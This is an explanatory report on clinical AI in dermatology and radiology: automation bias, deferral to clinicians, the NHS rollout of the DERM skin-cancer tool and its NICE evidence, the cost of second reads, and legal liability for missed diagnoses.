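Clinicians under time pressure might rely more on the software. Rosbach and colleagues tested this in their pathology experiment by giving the 28 experts a ten-second countdown for half of the tissue images. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results. The 2026 paper adds an analysis of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. Both papers use the same data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

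The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each image, and the errors below are in percentage points.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right answers overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

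On average, the experts were slightly more accurate with AI and a ten-second limit than alone with no time limit. This suggests that AI can make up for some of the accuracy lost to hurrying, though the experts always did the AI task second and may have improved with practice.

The countdown didn't change how often wrong advice led people to abandon a right answer. The researchers conclude that it made those mistakes more severe, but they had only 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied so much from case to case that an 8-point gap could easily be due to chance.

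The evidence that experts relied more on the AI when hurried is somewhat stronger. To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted each final estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. Without a time limit, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 and the expert's own had 0.57. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose to 0.48 and the expert's fell to 0.50. A separate measure of reliance also rose, by more than chance would easily explain. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

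Giving the AI's estimate a weight near 0.5 is sensible when it is as good as the expert's own. Worryingly, the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than theirs, although not as far.

The weights probably also exaggerate the AI's influence. An expert who looked at an image a second time would tend to correct some of their earlier error, so they would often move towards an accurate AI estimate even without seeing it. Hurried estimates are less precise, which could increase this effect.

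A countdown on each image also differs from the time pressure in a busy clinic, which comes from the number of patients still waiting. Clinicians there can choose to spend longer on a difficult case.

### Spending the saved seconds on disagreements

Time saved on easy images can pay for a longer look when the clinician and the software disagree. If total reading time stays the same:

extra seconds per disagreement = (share of easy images × seconds saved on each) ÷ share of images with a disagreement

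In Shin's study, the AI found nothing abnormal in 59% of X-rays, and radiologists saved about 2.2 seconds on each of those. If they disagreed with the AI on 5% of all X-rays, they could spend 26 extra seconds on each disagreement, about twice the usual reading time, before using up the time saved. If they disagreed on 20%, they could spend only 6.5 extra seconds on each.

The German software showed an alert when a radiologist had passed a mammogram that the software rated as highly suspicious. This happened in only 0.9% of examinations, which took a median of 99 seconds, compared with 30 for mammograms that the AI had neither tagged as normal nor rated as highly suspicious. Radiologists would need to save only about one second on each mammogram tagged as normal to make up for the difference.

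A skin clinic can more easily lose time overall, even if every clearance saves some, because the software flags so many harmless lesions. At 45% specificity, the software in the earlier example cleared 426 of 1,000 lesions and flagged 574. If each clearance saved the dermatologist five seconds, the clinic would lose time once each flag took more than 3.7 extra seconds to check. At 73% specificity, the software would clear 689 lesions and flag 311, and that limit would rise to 11 seconds.

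The time saved may come from images that the software has cleared, including those with cancers it missed. In Taib's mammogram study, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the software had failed to mark, and a dermatologist who hurries through cleared lesions could miss cancers in the same way. It would be safer to save time only on lesions that the dermatologist judged harmless before seeing the software's answer, although this would probably save less time.

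Clinicians may not spend the saved time on difficult cases unless the clinic plans for it. In Shin's study, radiologists read normal X-rays faster with AI but spent no extra time on the ones it flagged. If a clinic uses the saved time to add patients to each session, clinicians can't use it for a second look.

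## Which cases can the software decide without a clinician?

The NHS already lets software decide some skin cases without a clinician, whereas a radiologist still read every image in the Swedish mammography trial. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, DERM went live across 18 NHS trusts in south-east England in October 2026. It discharges patients without a dermatologist if it classes their lesions as harmless. The rollout extends coverage to 9 million more people, according to a company press release, *NHS England South East Rolls Out Skin Analytics' AI Skin Cancer Checks* (2026).

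### When a review is worth paying for

Deferral is a rule by which the software decides some cases and passes the rest to a clinician. The simplest rule sends a case to a clinician if:

probability that the software is wrong × cost of that error > cost of a review

Suppose the software is about to discharge a patient with a 0.7% chance of cancer, the rate among cleared lesions in the earlier example of 1,000 referrals. If a review costs £17, it is worth paying for when a missed cancer costs more than £17 ÷ 0.007, or about £2,400. If the patient's chance of cancer is 0.1%, a missed cancer would have to cost more than £17,000. The cost of a missed cancer includes the harm to the patient, so it is much higher for a melanoma than for a basal cell carcinoma.

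This rule assumes the clinician always corrects the software's mistakes. If clinicians catch only 60% of the cancers the software missed, the break-even cost in the first case rises from £2,400 to about £4,000. Clinicians also recall some patients who have nothing wrong with them, which adds to the cost of review.

### Learning the rule from past cases

Developers can pair a classifier with a component trained to pass a case to a clinician when the clinician is likely to do better. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, call this "learning to defer" and distinguish it from "learning to complement", in which the software combines its prediction with the clinician's.

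CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, decides when to accept an existing classifier's answer and when to defer to a clinician, without changing the classifier. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain that it needs three facts about each past case: the classifier's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. It doesn't need the images, and a few hundred cases are typically enough. CoDoC estimates whether the classifier or the clinicians were more accurate at each score. It usually accepts the classifier's answer when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a clinician.

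In a simulation on a large set of past UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading without missing more cancers. Clinicians would have had to read only a third as many cases. Nobody has shown that the same would happen in a working clinic.

A few hundred cases would also be too few for a skin clinic. Among 300 urgent referrals, about 18 patients would have cancer, and software with 95% sensitivity would miss only one. A clinic can't work out from one missed cancer how low a score must be to discharge a patient safely.

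The score at which the software can safely decide alone may also differ between groups of patients. If a classifier is less accurate on dark skin, a score that justifies discharging a patient with light skin may not justify discharging one with dark skin. Zhang and colleagues' system trains separate classifiers for different groups and learns how much to rely on each classifier and on the clinician. It doesn't require information about which group a new patient belongs to.

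*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that following whichever of the software and the clinician is more confident can go badly wrong, even when both are well calibrated. Suppose the software gives each of 500 lesions a 10% chance of being cancer, and 50 of them are. A dermatologist gives 60 of those lesions, including all 50 cancers, an 83% chance. Both are perfectly calibrated. But for each of the 60, the software's 90% confidence that the lesion is harmless exceeds the dermatologist's 83% confidence that it is cancer, so following the more confident of the two would miss all 50 cancers.

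According to the theorem, no rule for combining two calibrated predictors can guarantee that the pair will do at least as well as the worse of them, unless the rule effectively leaves the decisions to one of them. One exception is to let one predictor decide only the cases where it is certain, since high confidence isn't enough. Deferral may still work in practice, but a clinic needs data on how the software and its clinicians perform on the same cases, which is what CoDoC uses.

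### What clinicians do when the software holds back

Simulations like CoDoC's assume that clinicians who receive a deferred case will judge it as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 US hospital clinicians. As in the group's earlier study, the clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided which of three possible causes to treat. Some saw all of the AI's predictions. Others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them.

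The results below cover only decisions where the researchers had marked the AI's prediction as harmful. A false negative is a failure to treat a condition the patient had.

| | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Harmful prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Harmful prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives. Accuracy was still lower than with no AI, at 55% compared with 62%. That difference could be due to chance, but the rise in false negatives was statistically significant.

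Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all confirmed that it didn't mean that. Or the predictions they could still see may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. The second explanation wouldn't apply to skin software that withholds its only answer.

The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so the system withheld every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones. Real software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and would probably choose less accurately. However, clinicians who had used decision-support software before had only 2 points more false negatives when predictions were withheld, compared with 13 points among those who hadn't. Training might therefore help, although the experienced group also differed in other ways, such as including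 more physicians.

The result weakens the earlier estimate that hiding doubtful advice would make lay people more accurate, because that estimate assumed hidden advice has no effect. In triage, a clinic could put deferred patients in the ordinary queue without telling the dermatologist that the software had been unsure, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this.

### The argument for dividing cases instead of sharing them

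In a *Radiology* editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue that AI and radiologists should have separate roles, because radiologists who share the reading with AI can ignore it or rely on it too much. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the three arrangements they propose. AI can prepare the clinical background before the radiologist interprets the image, or the radiologist can interpret the image first and leave the report to the AI. In the third, called case allocation, AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

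In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) report an experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. The earlier chest X-ray study also favoured giving most cases to either the radiologist or the AI.

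But the newer experiment tested fact-checking, not medicine. Approving a false statement is a much less serious mistake than discharging someone with melanoma, so the best dividing line between cases the software decides and cases a clinician reviews could be very different in a clinic.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) works out when, in theory, it is better to let the AI decide alone. If people combined the AI's information with their own correctly, the AI alone would never be more accurate than the two together, because a person always has something to add. But if people double-count the information they share with the AI, the AI alone becomes the better choice once it is accurate enough. It only has to be more accurate than the person when the two rely on nearly the same information, but it needs a wider margin when they share less.

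Opponents of separation can therefore reasonably reply that clinicians should be trained to combine the evidence better. But the theory covers only accuracy. A dermatologist who reviews thousands of easy cases and improves accuracy only slightly may do more good by seeing other patients.

A more serious objection is that the software may give a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, for example when a rare cancer is missing from its training data, and under case allocation no clinician would look at that lesion. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes before hospitals adopt their proposals.

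### How DERM decides whom to discharge

The only final decision DERM can make without a clinician is to discharge a patient. A healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. DERM then assigns it one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, intra-epidermal carcinoma (an early form of squamous cell carcinoma), actinic keratosis, atypical mole or benign. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway with the result and advice on when to seek help again. If the label is a cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case online and decides what to do.

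DERM labels a lesion with the most serious diagnosis it flags as possible, which may not be the most likely one. This makes the label a poor diagnosis but a sensible basis for triage. DERM discharges a patient only if it finds nothing worse than a benign lesion.

DERM also doesn't assess every lesion. Charles Earnshaw and colleagues list their hospital trust's exclusions in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*. The trust excludes patients who are under 18 or have four or more lesions. It also excludes lesions that are ulcerated, wider than 2.3 cm, previously biopsied or obscured by hair, tattoos or scars, and any on the genitals, mucous membranes, palms or soles. These rules don't depend on the software's confidence, so they offer some protection in cases where it might give a wrong answer with high confidence. For example, they keep DERM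 from assessing melanomas on the hands and feet, which PanDerm often missed.

The exclusions also limit how much work the software can save. NICE reports that about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible at NHS services already using DERM. If the other 750 of 1,000 referrals had the same mix of lesions as the earlier example, DERM would clear about 320, or 32% of the total. In *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NHS England expects DERM to discharge a similar share, around 30% of cases.

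Some of those patients will still need a dermatologist. DERM recognises only a few types of benign lesion, and a patient discharged from the urgent pathway may have an inflammatory condition that needs treatment. A dermatologist might have diagnosed it at the first appointment, but the patient may now have to join the routine queue. NICE's committee therefore wasn't sure that DERM would free up dermatologists' time overall.

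### The evidence behind NICE's decision

NICE's committee considered two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists, one study of its use at two NHS trusts, and the company's own records from the NHS.

| Evidence | Sensitivity, DERM | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, DERM | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with face-to-face assessment, 2023 | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
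| Comparison with teledermatology, 2024 | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Two NHS trusts, 2023 | 96–100% | – | 70–73% | – |
| Company's NHS records, 2020–2023 | 97% | – | – | – |

DERM's sensitivity was slightly higher than the dermatologists' in one comparison and slightly lower in the other. Neither study tested whether DERM and the dermatologists were equivalent. In the comparison with teledermatology, the confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity ran from 84.7% to 98.1%, so DERM could be missing between about one in 50 and almost one in six cancers.

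The committee found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. When it discussed managing the risks, it made a stronger claim, that the evidence suggested DERM "would not miss more cancers" than a dermatologist. The data support the first statement better than the second, because small studies often fail to detect a real difference.

NICE's draft guidance had called for more research before the NHS used DERM. After a challenge, a resolution panel decided that the committee hadn't followed NICE's framework for early assessments. The panel thought the potential benefits were acceptable and that the NHS could manage the risks while it collected more evidence. So in May 2025, NICE recommended DERM as an option for three years, on condition that the company gathers more data and the NHS monitors the software's performance. After that, NICE will decide whether to recommend it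 for routine use.

The recommendation allows autonomous use for most patients, but NICE calls for a healthcare professional to review every case involving black or brown skin. The company's data showed no missed cancers in people with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, but included few cases. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses.

This precaution is cheap. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, patients with these skin types whom DERM would otherwise discharge are about 2–4% of all patients. Reviewing them at £17 each would cost £340 to £680 per 1,000 patients.

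NICE updated the guidance in March 2026. It left its recommendations unchanged and mainly changed the evidence it wants. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) originally classed a comparison of DERM's accuracy with teledermatology's as essential. The updated version classes it as helpful and rates the existing evidence as "good indirect evidence". It still requires data on accuracy for darker skin and on how DERM affects the workload of dermatology services. NICE also now wants results both for autonomous use and for use with a clinician's review. NICE could therefore approve DERM for routine use without better evidence on whether it misses more cancers than a teledermatologist.

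### From second reads to autonomous use

NHS England adds its own conditions. Patients must receive information and give consent before DERM analyses their images. Each site should consider starting with second reads and can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Cases involving black or brown skin should have a second read throughout the three years.

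A single site sees too few cancers to confirm DERM's sensitivity for itself, so "local confidence" can't mean that it has done so. Among 1,000 referrals with 60 cancers, software with 95% sensitivity would miss three cancers, and software with 90% sensitivity would miss six. A difference that small could easily be chance. A trial period can show whether staff take good photographs and apply the exclusions correctly, which is the purpose Skin Analytics gives for it. The NHS will have to pool data from many sites to find out whether DERM misses too many cancers.

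Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that DERM Zero, a version of its software that works with an ordinary smartphone, had been certified for autonomous assessments. The version NICE assessed used dermoscopic images, so its accuracy figures may not apply to DERM Zero.

### Four cancers among the planned discharges

Earnshaw and colleagues studied DERM's first three months at their trust in north-west England, starting in November 2024. DERM assessed 1,230 lesions. The trust didn't allow autonomous discharge, so a dermatologist reviewed the images whenever DERM would have discharged the patient.

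| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 21% | 61% |
| Exact diagnosis correct | 28.6% | 61.6% |

The first two rows cover the 353 lesions with a histopathology result and a DERM label, and the last covers 318 of them. The comparison, in which DERM appears better at detecting cancer, is unfair to the dermatologists. The researchers counted a cancer as missed by the dermatologist if it wasn't the first diagnosis on the biopsy request. In those cases the dermatologist had still been worried enough to request the biopsy, so the patient got the right diagnosis. The dermatologists had also met the patients in person and could see DERM's label, so their diagnoses weren't independent of DERM's.

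DERM's own figures also have verification bias because they include only biopsied lesions. Its true specificity is probably higher than the reported 21%, and its true sensitivity may be lower than reported.

DERM's low score for exact diagnosis is a poor measure of whether it can safely discharge patients. A mole labelled as melanoma counts as a wrong diagnosis, but the patient still sees a dermatologist. However, the wrong label could influence that dermatologist, and Earnshaw and colleagues suggest replacing the seven labels with "malignant", "premalignant" and "benign".

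The evidence on autonomous discharge comes from 311 cases that DERM assessed and a dermatologist then reviewed. The reviewers discharged 231 of these patients and recalled 80. Thirty-five of those recalled had a biopsy, and four had a cancer that DERM had classified as benign (three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma), so DERM would have discharged these four patients without the review.

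Assuming DERM had called all 311 lesions benign, at least four of them, or one in 78, were cancer. The rate was one in 142 in the example of 1,000 referrals, but with so few cancers among the 311 lesions, the difference could be due to chance. The true rate could also be higher than one in 78, because nobody biopsied the lesions of the 231 patients whom the reviewers discharged.

The software labelled another three cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis. At this trust, those patients saw a dermatologist. A trust that gave actinic keratoses low priority could have delayed these patients' cancer diagnoses, so the safety of autonomous use depends partly on which labels lead to an appointment and how soon.

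Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that it may be too early to remove human review entirely. NICE's reasoning suggests otherwise, but NICE asked whether DERM alone misses more cancers than a dermatologist alone. Earnshaw's results address a different question, showing that DERM and a dermatologist together miss fewer cancers than DERM alone. This would probably be true of any second reader. Two dermatologists would also find some cancers that one had missed, but the NHS doesn't routinely pay for two. The four cancers therefore show that a second read has some benefit, but not that DERM is less safe than ordinary teledermatology. The NHS has to decide whether that benefit is worth the cost.

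### What a second read costs

In the example of 1,000 urgent referrals, DERM clears 426 patients, three of whom have cancer. The company charges £17 for one of its dermatologists to review a case, so reviewing all 426 would cost £7,242. NICE's assessors estimated that a review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Review would then find about 1.8 more of the 60 cancers in the example, at roughly £4,000 each.

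Recalling patients may cost more than the reviews. At the two NHS trusts in NICE's evidence, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM had recommended. At that rate, they would recall 170 to 213 of the 426 patients, or about 95 to 118 people for each extra cancer found. If each recall led to a £100 appointment, the total cost per extra cancer would rise to between £13,000 and £16,000. The recalls would also use up much of the capacity that DERM was supposed to free.

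These inputs come from different studies and may not be compatible. The 45% specificity comes from the comparison with face-to-face assessment, while the overturn rate comes from trusts where DERM's specificity was 70% or more. At a specificity of 73%, DERM would clear 689 patients instead of 426, and reviewing them all would cost £11,713, or about £6,500 per extra cancer found.

Earnshaw's results let us check the first calculation using a single group of patients. Reviewing 311 cases at £17 each would cost £5,287. The reviewers recalled 80 patients and found four cancers, or about £1,300 and 20 recalls per cancer. That is much better value than in the first calculation. But three of the four were basal cell carcinomas, which the 6% cancer rate in the first calculation probably leaves out. If we count only the squamous cell carcinoma, the trust would have paid £5,287 and recalled 80 people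 to find one cancer.

So whether second reads are worthwhile depends heavily on how much the NHS values finding a basal cell carcinoma early. This cancer rarely spreads, and a patient given good advice will often come back if the lesion grows. A missed melanoma could be fatal. Earnshaw's reviewers found no melanomas among the planned discharges, but the study was too small to show how often one would be missed.

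Skin Analytics makes a similar calculation in favour of autonomous use. It estimates that dropping second reads would save a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments. Although the company has a commercial interest in wider use of DERM, its figures are lower than those from the first calculation, which gives about £72,000 and 1,700 to 2,130 recalls when scaled up to 10,000 referrals.

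Instead of reviewing every discharge or none, an NHS clinic could use DERM's internal scores to review only the cleared lesions that came closest to being flagged. Reviewing a third of the 426 would cost about £2,400 and might find most of the 1.8 cancers, but only if missed cancers tend to have borderline scores. Checking this would require data on a large number of missed cancers.

### What patients want

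Patients are more comfortable with AI that helps a clinician than with AI that replaces one. NICE's evidence included interviews with 21 people offered an assessment with DERM. They were very satisfied with the service, especially its speed, but some said a professional's review was important to their acceptance of AI. NICE's lay committee members preferred face-to-face assessment. They also worried that patients discharged by AI alone might not trust the result and would go back to their GP, which would undo some of the saving.

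A much larger study asked more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs to choose between hypothetical AI tools for detecting skin cancer in primary care. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) reports that avoiding missed cancers mattered most to all three groups, especially GPs. People also preferred a tool that a professional uses in a GP surgery to one that patients use alone at home.

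That preference isn't clear evidence that patients would reject DERM, because patients in the NHS pathway have already seen a GP and a member of staff takes the photographs. Participants also didn't have to choose between a quick answer from software and a longer wait for a dermatologist, which is often the choice in practice. In 2023/24, about 120,000 people on the urgent skin cancer pathway in England waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis or the all-clear. Informed consent lets patients make that choice, provided the clinic tells them how long each option takes and how often each one misses cancer.

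## Who is liable when the clinician, the AI or both are wrong?

A patient whose cancer went undetected may have a claim against the clinician, the hospital or the company that made the software. Proving that the diagnosis was wrong is not enough to win, because even careful dermatologists miss some melanomas, and software with 95% sensitivity misses one cancer in 20 even when it works as promised.

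### Negligence, defective products and the hospital's own duties

Most claims over a missed diagnosis allege negligence. In the US and Germany, the patient must prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused an injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). A clinician breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care, the care a competent clinician in the same field would give. US courts traditionally judged this by what doctors customarily did. Some now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, according to Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

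To prove causation, the patient has to show that earlier treatment would have led to a better result, which can be hard in skin cancer. A three-month delay in treating a basal cell carcinoma may leave a slightly larger scar, while the same delay with a melanoma could let it spread.

A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence. It also has its own duties, such as choosing suitable equipment, training staff to use it and acting on known faults. If a hospital used software to assess moles on the soles of the feet although the maker had excluded them, it could be negligent even if all its staff had followed instructions.

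Product liability concerns the software itself. Where this liability is strict, the patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

### Why usual practice is the safest course

In 2019, the law scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen worked out in JAMA how US negligence law would probably treat a doctor who takes advice from an AI. The advice could be to give usual or unusual care, it could be right or wrong, and the doctor could follow or reject it. That makes eight scenarios. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that a doctor would be liable only for departing from the standard of care and injuring the patient as a result. That rule gives the following outcomes:

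| AI recommends | AI is | Doctor | Patient injured? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Right | Follows | No | No |
| Usual care | Right | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Usual care | Wrong | Follows | Yes | No |
| Usual care | Wrong | Rejects | No | No |
| Unusual care | Right | Follows | No | No |
| Unusual care | Right | Rejects | Yes | No |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Follows | Yes | Yes |
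| Unusual care | Wrong | Rejects | No | No |

A doctor who gives usual care is not liable, whatever the AI recommends and however accurate it is. Suppose usual care for a changing, irregular mole is to cut it out, and the software advises leaving 1,000 such moles alone. If it is wrong about five of them, a dermatologist who follows the advice spares 995 patients an operation but risks five lawsuits, while one who operates on all 1,000 risks none. Price and colleagues therefore wrote that the legally safest way to use AI is to confirm decisions the doctor would have made anyway, and warned that this would waste much of its value.

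They expected the law to change. According to HealthExec, they thought doctors would probably be able to defend unusual care by citing an AI's advice well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting such advice. Consulting an AI could eventually become part of the standard of care, according to MedTech Dive.

The scheme fits treatment decisions better than it fits reading an image. A dermatologist who overrules an AI flag is judging that the lesion is harmless, not choosing an unusual treatment, and the legal question is whether a competent dermatologist could have made the same judgement.

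### How lay people and doctors judge the same choices

Tobia and colleagues tested the scheme in 2020 on a US sample. Participants read about a doctor who was treating ovarian cancer and received advice from an AI on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The usual dose was 900 mg and the unusual one 4,500 mg. The doctor's choice always harmed the patient, so the experiment covered the four rows of the table that involve an injury. Participants rated how reasonable the choice was on a scale from 1 to 7, with higher ratings implying less liability.

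Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in the US and Germany in 2023 and 2024. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while US juries hear competing experts hired by each side.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, repeat | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, followed | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
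| Usual dose, rejected | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Unusual dose, followed | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

All the groups thought it more reasonable to follow advice to give usual care than to reject it, as the scheme predicts. But they gave doctors little or no credit for rejecting unusual advice and sticking to usual care. In 2020, Americans rated those doctors as less reasonable than those who had followed the AI. Following usual practice may therefore protect a doctor less in front of a jury than Price and colleagues expected.

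The pattern was similar in the repeat study, but among Americans the penalty for rejecting advice to give usual care was 0.7 points rather than the original 1.9. The two studies recruited participants differently, so the smaller penalty doesn't show that attitudes had changed.

Tacconelli and colleagues describe following and rejecting unusual advice as statistically equivalent. They counted any difference smaller than half a standard deviation (about 0.8 points for the US public) as equivalent. The 0.7-point penalty that they treat as important is below that threshold, so a difference large enough to matter in court could still count as equivalent.

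### What courts have decided

Experts cited in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) say there are still few precedents on how AI changes a doctor's liability. This is unsurprising, since most malpractice cases settle privately and the rest can take years.

The most relevant ruling is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in May 2023. It concerned software that compared heart-test results with preset protocols, and the ruling did not depend on machine learning. The facts come from the opinion on Justia.

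Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart tests because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic's staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software produced a report that labelled his heart ultrasound "normal". One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images while Sampson was alive. A nurse practitioner went through the report with him and, according to his mother, told him he was healthy. He died weeks later of an inherited heart muscle disease.

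His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. The company's contract left final decisions about patient care to the clinic, and the court held that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, making diagnoses and referring patients.

The ruling protects software makers less than Bettelheim (2026) suggests in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, which attributes the company's escape from liability to that contract. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for having accurate protocols, but Sampson's widow neither alleged nor offered evidence of a failure in either. A patient who could show that a classifier's threshold was badly set would be making a different claim from hers.

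The court also revived Sampson's fraud claim against HeartWise, which had advertised a "comprehensive" screening, because there was enough evidence that she had relied on that description. A maker of skin-lesion software could face a similar claim if it advertised a tool as detecting skin cancer in general when the tool couldn't recognise rare types.

The Supreme Court also sent the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors back to the lower court, but for a procedural reason. It didn't decide whether the doctors had been negligent in relying on the report, the question that matters most to a clinician using AI.

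### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues have used simulated lawsuits to study how AI affects jurors. For a 2025 study in NEJM AI, they recruited 1,334 US adults. About half read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the others about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether jurors learned the AI's error rate. The figures for the brain bleed, including those in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), were:

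| Role of the AI | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI was right and the radiologist disagreed with it, the share of jurors siding with the patient was nearly 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. When the AI was also wrong, the share was only six points lower than with no AI, a difference that could easily be chance with about 130 jurors in each group. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI found the cancer, more than when the AI missed it too.

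Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as "magic" and are more forgiving once they learn that it makes mistakes. Jurors who were told the error rate were also more lenient towards radiologists who had overruled a correct AI. But the 33% figure may have another explanation. Those jurors had learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. If such errors were rare, the jurors may have concluded that the bleed was hard to see or that trusting the AI was reasonable.

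Such figures could help defend a dermatologist who used software like that in the earlier example of 1,000 urgent referrals and missed a melanoma it had flagged. Jurors who hear only that the software flagged the melanoma may think the dermatologist ignored a clear warning. Telling them that nine in ten flags are false alarms gives them a reason to see the miss as an ordinary error of judgement.

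Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the order of work affects blame, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, March 2026). They gave 282 adults, acting as jurors, the brain-bleed case, in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. The difference was 21.8 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33.

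AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that 52.9% is close to the earlier result for a radiologist with no AI. Reading first therefore appears to remove the penalty for disagreeing with the software. But the radiologist who did so also read a second time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a second look from that of an independent first opinion.

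The legal case for clinicians answering before they see the AI's output is therefore stronger than the clinical evidence that doing so makes diagnoses more accurate. But it may not help every clinician. The radiologist in the study gave the same answer both times. The researchers haven't tested the case of a dermatologist who records "suspicious" and then discharges the patient because the software disagrees, which would create evidence for the patient's lawyer.

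### The pressure to biopsy

These results give clinicians a selfish reason to act on an AI flag even when they are confident it is wrong. A missed melanoma can lead to a lawsuit in which the flag is the main evidence, while a patient whose biopsy shows a harmless mole rarely sues. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, who argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI and that this causes patients extra tests and anxiety.

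Following the software's all-clear gives a dermatologist no matching protection. If usual practice is to biopsy a lesion, a dermatologist who skips the biopsy on the software's advice and misses a cancer is liable under Price's scheme. The mock jurors weren't clearly more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake as the clinician, unless they knew its error rate. Legal risk therefore gives dermatologists another reason to do extra biopsies, which they already leaned towards in the survey described earlier.

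If fear of a lawsuit led clinicians to biopsy even a tenth of the 517 patients falsely flagged in the example, about 52 more patients per 1,000 would have an unnecessary biopsy.

Nobody knows how closely real verdicts would follow these experiments. The jurors read a short description and did not hear opposing experts or deliberate. They also knew that the patient had been badly harmed and that the AI had been right, which can make a difficult image seem easy in hindsight. Real jurors would know this too, but a defence expert could show them the scan. Tobia and colleagues add that likely verdicts influence settlements, so jurors' attitudes matter even in cases that never reach trial.

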